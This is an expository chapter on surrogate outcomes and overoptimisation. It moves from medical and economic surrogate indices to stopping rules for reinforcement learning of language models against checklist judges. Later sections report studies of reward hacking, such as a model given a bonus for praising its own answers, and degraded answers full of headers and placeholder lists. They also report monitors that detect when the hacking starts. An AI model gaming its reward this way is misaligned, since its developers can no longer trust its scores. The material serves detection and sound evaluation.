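In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the conditions that a surrogate must meet, which *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists in plain terms. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, the outcome must depend on the surrogate, and the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. This last condition is *Prentice's criterion*. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, it requires

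P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

Once a patient's S is known, also knowing their treatment, W, should not help predict Y. For a medical model, W is the choice between the old model and the trained one, and S is the index. Among patients who received answers that score 0.7, outcomes should be equally good whichever model wrote the answer. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this demanding standard probably unrealistic.

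The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case of a surrogate that failed. People with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die of heart problems, so researchers hoped that drugs that suppress those beats would prevent sudden deaths. They chose patients whose irregular beats a drug could suppress, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on encainide or flecainide died over an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The drugs also increased the deaths they were meant to prevent. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 93% of patients on the drugs were free of cardiac arrest and arrhythmic death after a year, compared with 96% on placebo.

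Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways this can happen.

The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as when padding hides a medical answer's urgent advice.

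A hidden factor may also influence both the surrogate and the outcome, as medical knowledge influences both citations and good advice. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a company that ignores such factors may increase short-term engagement but eventually lose more customers.

The paradox can also arise when the surrogate improves for some people and gets worse for others. Suppose 90% of a medical model's questions are routine and 10% are emergencies. On routine questions, training raises the index by 0.1 and improves health by 0.1 units per patient. In emergencies, it lowers the index by 0.2 and reduces health by 2 units per patient. The average index rises by 0.07, but average health falls by 0.11. In this example, a higher index improves every patient's health and training affects health only through the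 index, so a developer would find the problem only by looking at emergencies separately.

### Letting the outcome set the weights

A single early measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several, with weights that come from data on the real outcome instead of from the designer's judgement. Their method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment in which researchers know who received the treatment and have the early measurements, but not yet the outcome. The other is a set of older records that contain the early measurements and the outcome. From the older records, they estimate

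index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average outcome for people with early measurements s and background characteristics x. They then calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the treated and untreated averages is the estimated effect on the outcome.

If the relationship is linear, the index is a weighted sum. Suppose older records show that each extra point in maths goes with a chance of finishing school that is 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one that is 0.2 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the estimated effect on finishing school is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6 percentage points.

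The estimate is right under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness:* people with the same background characteristics received the treatment as if at random. A randomised experiment guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy:* the early measurements together meet Prentice's criterion.
- *Comparability:* people with the same early measurements and background have the same distribution of outcomes in the experiment as in the older records. The records must also cover the range of values that appears in the experiment.

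Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme that California offered to welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside, 4,405 people joined the programme and 1,040 formed the control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to predict that figure without the later Riverside results, using an index built from the records of 13,725 people at three other sites.

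| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Effect predicted by the index | Effect the early data miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | −0.5 |

With six quarters of data, assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate nearly double the true effect, because the programme's benefit faded. The index's estimate from the same data was close to the true effect, more than seven years before the full results were available. But after one quarter the index was badly wrong, and someone without the later data couldn't have known how long to wait. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have already matched long-term results for a given type of programme.

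The last column comes from a direct test of surrogacy. Because the later outcomes were available, the researchers checked whether being in the programme still predicted employment among people with the same early measurements. After six quarters it hardly did. Comparability failed a similar test. People in Riverside had an employment rate 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early measurements and background, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

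The index worked in this case even though one assumption was false, but the data alone would not have ruled out a very different result. Using six quarters and dropping the surrogacy assumption, Athey and colleagues could say only that the effect lay between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Dropping comparability instead gave a range from −7.6 to +19.4.

### Fitting weights to past experiments

Companies that run many experiments can learn from how past changes affected people, which avoids some of the confounding in ordinary records. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this, developed at Google to predict a product change's effect on a slow, noisy long-term measure by combining its effects on several faster ones.

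Let Δᴺ be a change's true effect on the long-term measure, and let Δ̂ᴾ be the list of its measured effects on the components. Tripuraneni and colleagues choose weights w, none negative and adding up to 1, that maximise what they call *proxy quality*:

corr(Δᴺ, w·Δ̂ᴾ).

This is the correlation, across experiments, between the true long-term effect and the measured effect on the index. For a single component it equals

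corr(Δᴺ, Δᴾ) ÷ √(1 + noise/signal),

where Δᴾ is the change's true effect on the component, the signal is the variance of these true effects across experiments, and the noise is the variance of the measurement error within one experiment. A good component must therefore agree with the long-term outcome and also be easy to measure.

The best weights depend on the size of the experiment because the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of users. Suppose component A has a correlation of 0.8 with the long-term effect and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8 in an experiment on a million users, while component B has a correlation of 0.4 and a ratio of 0.5. With a million users, the quality of A is 0.27 and that of B is 0.33, so B is the better guide. With 100 million users, the quality of A is 0.77 and that of B is 0.40. The weight on A in the best combination likewise increases as the experiment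 grows.

Components that move together share their weight. The same mathematics leads an investor who wants high returns with little risk to avoid putting too much money into two shares that rise and fall together. If three components are equally good guides with equal variances, but two have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent, the best weights are about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49. The two near-duplicates together get roughly the same weight as the independent component, which corrects the double counting that equal weights would cause.

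Past experiments can make a component look better than it is. If the treated group happens to have more enthusiastic users, the component and the long-term measure will both be higher in that group, even if the change had no effect. In an artificial example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2 and the measurement errors a correlation of 0.7. The raw results would then have a correlation of about 0.53. The researchers use a statistical model to separate the true effects from the shared errors before they fit the weights.

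The method was tested on 307 past experiments, with the weights fitted on some and evaluated on the rest. One score was the number of experiments in which the index and the long-term measure both detected an effect in the same direction, minus the number in which they contradicted each other, scaled to a maximum of 1. The new index scored 0.67, while an index fitted with an earlier method and the best single component each scored 0.61. The proxy quality was 0.30, so even the best index was a weak guide to the long-term effect of any one change.

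### Adding more components

Rich data allow a developer to use dozens of early measurements, each of them unreliable. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, study the case in which all the measurements reflect a hidden state, such as a customer's satisfaction, that determines the outcome. When researchers fit an index to noisy measurements, it underestimates the treatment's effect. With k measurements of a single hidden state, each with independent errors, the index captures

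k × Var(state) ÷ (k × Var(state) + Var(error))

of the true effect. If the error variance is four times that of the state, one measurement captures 20% of the effect, four capture 50% and 36 capture 90%.

With many measurements, ordinary regression gives unstable weights. Lal and colleagues recommend *ridge regression*, which shrinks all the weights towards zero. This makes the underestimate slightly worse but the weights much steadier. In their simulations with several hidden states, ridge regression worked clearly better than the common practice of keeping only the ten measurements with the largest weights. They also found that a new measurement helps most if it covers a part of the hidden state that the others measure poorly.

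Suppose a model learns during training to raise every component by the same amount while the hidden state stays the same. The index then predicts an improvement that doesn't exist, and the formula gives the share of the false gain that the index counts as real. That share is 20% with one component and 90% with 36. Adding components improves the estimate when the hidden state really changes, but it also gives more credit to a false gain that all the components share. Adding them is still worthwhile if they would fail in different ways, because 36 varied components are harder to inflate together than one.

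### How often do early and late decisions agree?

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked a surrogate index against later results at Netflix. The index used 14 days of daily data on a measure to predict that measure's average over 63 days. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. The 200 tests covered 1,098 changed versions of the algorithms that personalise what Netflix shows its members.

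The index and the 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right 79% of the time, which makes the 95% less impressive. The 95% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's report that the index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, because the two could then have agreed in at most about 92.5%.

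Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant positive effect at 63 days. Netflix would have launched 65% of the changes that the longer tests supported, and none that proved significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that it could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more tests, since two-week tests could raise its testing capacity by up to 300%.

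This was a fairly easy test for an index because the first 14 days made up 22% of the 63-day average. Both figures also came from the same users, so a chance difference in the early data affected both. Netflix has also used an index with fitted weights. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company compared one with its previous measure on 123 past tests, adopted it, and then calculated it for 257 tests.

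Specialists from other companies have had similar experiences. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that changes that help in the short run rarely do harm in the long run, and that an outcome's early value is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value. They said reversals are more common with content quality, aggressive monetisation of games, and pricing. They also acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce and that companies usually stop obviously bad experiments early.

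### Changes chosen to raise the index

In all these studies, the weights come from past behaviour or from changes people made for ordinary reasons. For instance, a team improves a recommendation algorithm, and users both click more and stay longer. Training a model to maximise the index selects for whatever raises it most, and the resulting changes may have little in common with the earlier ones.

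One workshop participant described how this happens without any machine learning. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that brought more users back after 7 days also brought more back after 60. A team could raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the notification might not give anyone a reason to stay. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but a misleading headline can attract clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's site to the measure would reduce the error, at least until someone found a way to raise that time too.

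Both examples violate comparability, because the same early measurement no longer implies the same outcome. The records may also contain no answers like the trained model's. If no earlier answer met 28 of 30 criteria, an index fitted to earlier answers can only extrapolate to one that does. A developer can check for this before outcomes arrive by counting the trained model's answers whose component scores are unlike any in the records.

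*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at the Boston Globe that comes closer to testing an index under optimisation. The researchers first gave a temporary discount to 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers, chosen partly at random. They then used six months of data on payments and reading habits to build an index of long-term revenue, and calculated which subscribers the newspaper should offer discounts to in order to maximise the index.

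Yang and colleagues proved that optimising the index can still work when it mispredicts the size of effects, as long as it ranks the available actions correctly for each type of person. After 18 months, they could compare the rule learned from the index with one learned from actual revenue. The rule from the index earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more, so the difference may have been due to chance. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat offering no discounts.

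This is encouraging evidence that an index can stay valid under optimisation, but the optimiser could only choose who received a discount that people had designed, whereas a language model can choose among an enormous number of possible answers. The comparison also reused data from the first experiment instead of following subscribers under the new rule. Yang and colleagues estimate that their approach was worth $4–5 million over three years, but that figure relies on the index's own predictions of revenue.

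### Holdout groups and outcome audits

The most direct test is to use the optimised model and wait for the outcomes. In a *randomised holdout*, a company keeps a random group of users on the old version for months or years while everyone else gets the new one. Because the groups are random, any later difference in outcomes is due to either the new version or luck, and luck is unlikely if the groups are large enough.

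Early results can reverse over time, as a Facebook holdout experiment shows. Sigerson and colleagues report that Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote low-quality posts, such as clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, and posts appeared on their screens about 0.4% more often. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the same pattern when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout group. In both cases, an index based on the first few weeks would have favoured the worse version.

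The workshop participants agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long-run experiments. Checking an index takes far fewer experiments than building one. Learning the weights from experiments alone requires at least as many experiments as components, so a checklist with 30 criteria would need at least 30. A single experiment is enough to find out whether a particular trained model has improved the outcome.

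A developer of a medical model could randomly assign patients to the starting model, a version from early in training or the final version. The early version helps show whether outcomes improved at first during training and then got worse. Each version has to stay unchanged until the results arrive, or the developer won't know which version the results apply to. Some weeks later, researchers contact a random sample of patients from each group to find out what care they received and whether it was right. The researchers need to try equally hard to reach patients in every group, because those who reply may differ from those who don't.

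Such an *outcome audit* may need to be large. If 60% of patients get the right care, reliably detecting a change of two percentage points takes about 9,400 patients with known outcomes in each group. A smaller audit could concentrate on emergencies, where a failure does the most harm and might change outcomes more.

The developer should first compare average outcomes between the groups, then compare the difference with what the index predicted. If the index predicted a gain of four points and the audit finds a loss of one, the index has failed for this model, however well it predicted the effects of earlier changes. Comparing only patients whose answers had the same score would test Prentice's criterion directly, but Yang and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead when something unmeasured affects both the score and the outcome. For example, if the trained model scores 0.7 on difficult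 cases where the old model scored 0.4, its patients at 0.7 would be sicker than the old model's, and worse outcomes among them wouldn't prove that its advice was worse.

### Audit tests in schools

Education researchers have long compared scores on tests that carry rewards with scores on tests that don't. Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing, calls the second kind an *audit test*. If pupils have learned more mathematics, they should do better on other good mathematics tests as well as on the one their school prepared them for.

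In 1991 Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues reported on a large school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Scores fell by about half a school year after the switch, then recovered within four years. The researchers gave the old test to a random sample of classes. Performance on it had dropped by about as much as scores on the new test had risen, which showed that pupils had become better at whichever test the district was using.

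In their 1998 report *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Sheila Barron compared gains on Kentucky's own test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Kentucky rewarded schools for raising scores on the state test and could penalise those that fell behind. The national test, which is given to samples of pupils across the country, had no consequences for Kentucky's schools. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, while scores on the national test barely moved. In mathematics, both sets of scores rose between 1992 and 1996, but the gains on the state test were about four times as large.

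Some of the extra gain may have been real if teachers concentrated on skills that Kentucky valued and the national test neglected. But Kentucky had based its test partly on the national one, which makes it hard to explain why such a large gain in reading did not carry over at all. Pupils also have little reason to try hard on a test that doesn't count. Low effort would reduce their scores in every year, though, so it could hide an improvement only if effort fell over the same period. A more serious limitation is that the audit test is also a surrogate, so the comparison cannot establish how either set of gains affected pupils' later education or work.

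Athey and colleagues suggest that using several tests as surrogates can reduce the problem of teaching to the test. But once scores on a test are rewarded, that test can no longer serve as the audit. In 2010 Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed building the audit into the rewarded test by including questions designed to be less vulnerable to coaching. Pupils would try equally hard on both sorts of question because they couldn't tell them apart. The audit questions would have to change regularly, or teachers would learn to prepare pupils for those too.

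## Deciding when the index has stopped tracking the target

Audits and holdout groups can take months to produce results, and by then training has usually finished. The developer therefore uses the held-out check to decide whether to continue or stop, plotting the index and the check's reference score against optimisation pressure and looking for the point where they diverge.

Training steps are the simplest measure of pressure. Gao and colleagues use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps, and either axis gives a curve of about the same shape. Plotting the reference score against the index itself is better for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection, and it made the two methods look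 much more alike in their experiments.

The index and reference score curves should come from the same answers. If the index comes from training questions and the reference score from new ones, a gap may mean only that the new questions are harder.

### Four patterns

If the index and a measurement not used in training both rise, the developer can go on training. But that measurement may share the index's faults. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a strong judge, the reference panel's score rose with the index, yet judges without a checklist preferred the untrained model.

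*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar failure, in which researchers deliberately biased the reward by giving a model a bonus for praising its own answers while training it to follow instructions. The model's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 31.7 to 23.7, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the problem.

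If the index rises while the check stays flat, further training is adding nothing that the check can measure. The new points may come from the judge's mistakes, or real losses may be cancelling real gains. The check may also have reached its ceiling, which the developer can test by using it to score excellent answers written by experts. If those score clearly higher than the model's, the check still has room to rise and the developer should stop training.

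If the index rises while the check falls, the model has probably been overoptimised, and the developer should go back to an earlier version. This conclusion holds only if the fall is larger than chance would produce and the reference judge makes the same errors as before.

A constant offset between the index and the reference score is no reason to stop training. If the index is 20 points higher throughout, the training judge may simply be more lenient.

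People can disagree about when noisy curves began to diverge, so the planted-bias study used a fixed rule. The rule placed the start of reward hacking at the first step at which two smoothed signals had both passed their thresholds. The signals were the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds on each run. In five runs, the choice of thresholds moved the start by at most 46 steps, but in another the start ranged from step 301 to step 443.

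Hacking began between step 68 and step 478 in six of the eight settings and did not appear in the other two. A few hundred good steps are therefore weak evidence that the next few hundred will also be good. Shortcuts tended to appear late if they were associated with worse answers early in training.

Comparing early answers with late ones also helps. In the same study, a language model agent that made this comparison located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately detected no hacking in three of the six runs.

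### A run that went past its peak

*Rubric Dropout* proposes a remedy for reward hacking, but it also reports training runs without it. The researchers used GRPO on medical and science checklists, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered questions from a separate benchmark, and both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token, so the researchers used it only for these evaluations.

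The medical model, Qwen3-8B, answered the 1,000 questions of HealthBench-Hard. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The reward averaged 98% on the training questions late in training.

The science model answered 368 research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark. Its reference score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. Smaller models followed the same pattern.

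| Model | HealthBench-Hard: peak | HealthBench-Hard: average, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA: peak | ResearchQA: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

A biased reference judge might seem to explain the declines. To see when it could, write the reference score at step t as Tₜ + bₜ, where T is the target and b the judge's average error. The change between steps s and t is then

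(Tₜ − Tₛ) + (bₜ − bₛ).

If the error is constant, the second bracket is zero, so a fixed bias shifts the curve without changing its shape. *Rubric Dropout* therefore ignores the size of the gap between the judges and treats only their divergence as a sign of hacking.

The argument fails if the judge's errors change as the policy changes. Suppose the reference judge gives lower scores to answers with headed lists, and training leads the model to use them in every answer. The reference score could then fall even if the advice were as good as before.

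*Rubric Dropout* acknowledges this gap and offers two further kinds of evidence. When the judges disagreed about a criterion at step 600, the training judge was nearly always the one that gave credit. This shows that the judges differed systematically, but not which was right. The answers themselves are better evidence. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer hit the length limit. Readers would probably agree that those answers had got worse, though the length limit may account for some of the fall.

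A developer can measure the change in the judge's errors directly by having doctors rate answers from the peak version and the latest version on the judge's scale, without knowing which version wrote each answer. If the judge's average is two points below the doctors' for the peak version and five points below for the latest one, the change in the judge's errors accounts for three points of the fall. If the difference is the same for both versions, the fall is real by the doctors' standard.

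### Formulas for the peak

In 2022, Gao and colleagues tried to predict where the peak would come. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then optimised against the small models and measured the result with the large one. If R is the gain in the reference score, their formulas are

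R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α means a larger gain, and a larger β means the gain disappears sooner.

R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and the gain there is βd.

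For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 1.02 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so stopping somewhat early sacrifices little of the gain. A search of 100 candidates achieves 94% of the maximum gain, slightly more than a search of 60,000. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at d = 4.5 and falls to zero by d = 12.2.

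Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results of a search of 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

### What later work found

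*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human ones. Quality again rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but the quadratic in d that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n fitted about equally well, so the results support a rise and fall without settling the exact shape of the curve. When the KL constraint was loose, most models peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so a developer who checks only at the end of each pass can miss the peak.

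The amount of training data also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law for reward models that learn from M comparisons. With a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once the divergence K exceeds roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the data cannot support further gains. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the useful divergence by only about log 10, or 2.3. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed √log M closely, although log M fitted nearly as well in several settings. The law doesn't apply directly to a hand-weighted checklist, which isn't learned from comparisons. It also describes only the best achievable gain, not how steeply quality falls after the peak.

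The same problem occurs when a model searches for good outputs after training. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's control model chose among candidate actions using a combination of safety and task scores. The more candidates it searched, the more often it picked actions whose scores were too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to find where the true reward peaks, but the method requires scoring a sample of answers once with both the index and the true reward.

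Checklist rewards can produce the same rise and fall, but perhaps at a different pace. Under the reinforcement learning formula, a policy at c times the peak's distance keeps a fraction c(1 − log c) of the peak gain. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200. If distance grew in proportion to steps, step 450 was 2.25 times as far, and the formula predicts that the model would keep 43% of its gain. It kept at least three quarters. This is one run, and its distance may have grown more slowly than the calculation assumes. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score showed no such decline. Developers should therefore allow for a possible peak, but not rely on the 2022 formulas to predict when it will come.

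### A stopping rule with a guarantee

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the target during training. They worked with small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, where they could calculate the true reward of every policy. They rescaled that reward to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best. The *normalised drop height* is the highest true reward reached as optimisation pressure increases, minus the true reward at full pressure. If the true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6, the drop height is 0.2.

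A drop occurred in 19.3% of their experiments. They made the faulty rewards by mixing the true reward with a random one, and the figure depends on that method, so it isn't an estimate for real indices.

One explanation for why the index stops tracking the target is geometric. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a region with flat walls, and the index and the target each increase fastest in one fixed direction. Training first moves the policy in the index's direction. If this is less than 90° from the target's direction, the target rises too. When the policy reaches a wall, it has to move along the wall, and this new direction may lower the target.

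The stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the index and the target. Suppose the policy is moving at an angle φ to the index's direction. The index then gains at cos φ times its maximum rate. In the worst case, the target's direction lies a further θ away, so the target starts to fall when φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. The developer should therefore stop when

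gain in index ÷ distance moved < sin θ × maximum rate of gain.

If θ is 30°, training stops when the index is rising at half its maximum rate. As long as the true angle is no larger than θ, and the rate of gain only declines during training, the target cannot have fallen before that point. The rule prevented every drop in the target in the experiments, but it often stopped training too early because it assumes the worst possible target. The average loss was 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

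Nobody can record how often a language model produces each possible text, so a developer would need a substitute for distance. Using d might not work, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments the index eventually rose roughly in proportion to d, even where the reference score was falling. The index's gain per unit of d would then never drop low enough to stop training. The index's curve is therefore a poor guide for when to stop, and the developer still needs the check.

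### How many questions the check needs

A small fall on the check may be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. This removes much of the variation caused by some questions being harder than others.

If the differences have a standard deviation of s, and δ is the smallest fall that matters, the number of questions needed is

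n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of size δ. To detect a fall of 3 points when s is 30, the developer needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 3² = 784 questions.

| Fall to detect | Questions needed (s = 30) |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 71 |
| 5 points | 283 |
| 3 points | 784 |
| 2 points | 1,764 |
| 1 point | 7,056 |

The 300-question check recommended earlier can reliably detect a fall of about 5 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) notes that smaller effects can still be detected, but are missed more often than found. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing has fallen. The developer should calculate a 95% interval for the change, which is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the per-question differences and n is the number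 of questions. With 300 questions, an observed change of zero is compatible with a fall of up to 3.4 points.

Using the same questions at both checkpoints greatly reduces the number needed. If the scores at each checkpoint have a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.5, their differences also have a standard deviation of 30. With different questions at each checkpoint, detecting the same 3-point fall would take 1,568 questions per checkpoint.

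Drawing several answers to each question also reduces the noise. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scores and evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's average score by a third, and four cut it by half. The reduction cannot exceed two thirds, because more answers do not remove the variation between questions. Miller advises against making the model's answers less random to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being measured.

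Related questions carry less information than independent ones. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the required number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related questions and ρ is the correlation of the differences within a group. If a medical check has ten variants of each case and ρ is 0.1, it needs 1.9 times as many questions, or about 1,490 instead of 784. Miller found that ignoring such groups can understate the standard error by a factor of three.

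Adding more questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. *Rubric Dropout* ran one medical setting twice, and the two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1 late in training. A developer can ignore this variation when only checking whether a run's latest version is worse than its peak version, but needs several runs with each index to show that one index is better than another.

### How a check wears out

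Choosing the version that scores highest on the check makes that version look better than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and the developer tests each on the same 300 questions. If s is 30, each checkpoint's average has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 30/√(2 × 300), or 1.2 points. The highest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the winner appears 2.3 points better than it is. Later checkpoints then appear to have declined, even though they are as good as the winner.

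Chance could explain some of the 3-point medical fall in *Rubric Dropout*. With 1,000 questions, 30 evaluations and the same s, it could raise the peak by up to about 1.4 points. The fall on ResearchQA is far too large for chance to explain, and the smaller medical models fell by more than 3 points, so the overall pattern still looks real.

The remedy is to choose a version on one set of questions and measure it on another, but this works only once. If the developer then changes the index, trains again and reuses the second set, that set starts to influence the choice too. After dozens of rounds, the developer has selected for high scores on the second set, much as best-of-n selects for high scores on the index. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list checking a stopping condition among the ordinary practices that can cause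 this.

A *reusable holdout* limits what the developer learns from each use. The Thresholdout algorithm keeps one set of data open and the other locked. When the developer asks for an average, it compares the two sets. If they agree closely, the developer learns only that they agree. If they don't, the algorithm returns the locked set's average with random noise added. The number of questions the developer can safely ask grows exponentially with the size of the locked set, provided that the number of disagreements grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this cap on disagreements as the method's main limit. The added noise also makes small falls harder to detect.

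Dwork and colleagues' other method is easier to adopt. Someone else keeps the locked set and answers only yes-or-no questions, such as "Has the score fallen by a significant amount?" After k answers there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be on fresh data. If that chance is 1 in 100,000 for a single fresh test, it is at most about 1% after ten answers.

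Both methods protect against overfitting to particular questions, but not against the developer's revisions gradually exploiting a blind spot in the reference judge. The final check therefore needs different judges, preferably people, as well as new questions.

### A rule to fix before training

The developer should write down the stopping rule before training starts, because anyone who sets the thresholds after seeing the curves can usually find some that justify carrying on. The rule below suits a medical model evaluated every 25 steps, and its numbers assume s is 30. The developer can check that assumption by giving the same questions to the starting model and an early checkpoint.

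The rule uses three sets of questions. The routine set has 300 questions, and the developer can look at its results freely. A colleague keeps a confirmation set of 784 questions and answers only yes or no. The final set stays unused until training is over. To reduce noise, the routine score at any step is the average of the last three evaluations.

| What happens | What the developer does |
|---|---|
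| The index and the routine score both rise | Continues to the planned last step, but not beyond it |
| The routine score reaches no new high for 150 steps while the index rises | Stops training |
| The routine score is at least 2 points below its high at two evaluations in a row while the index rises | Pauses, and asks the colleague to compare the best version with the latest one on the confirmation set |
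| The colleague finds a fall whose 95% interval excludes zero | Stops training |
| The colleague finds no such fall | Resumes training |
| Training ends for any reason | Keeps the earliest version whose routine score is within 1.7 points of the highest |
| A version has been chosen | Has doctors compare its answers with the untrained model's on the final set, without a checklist and without knowing which is which |

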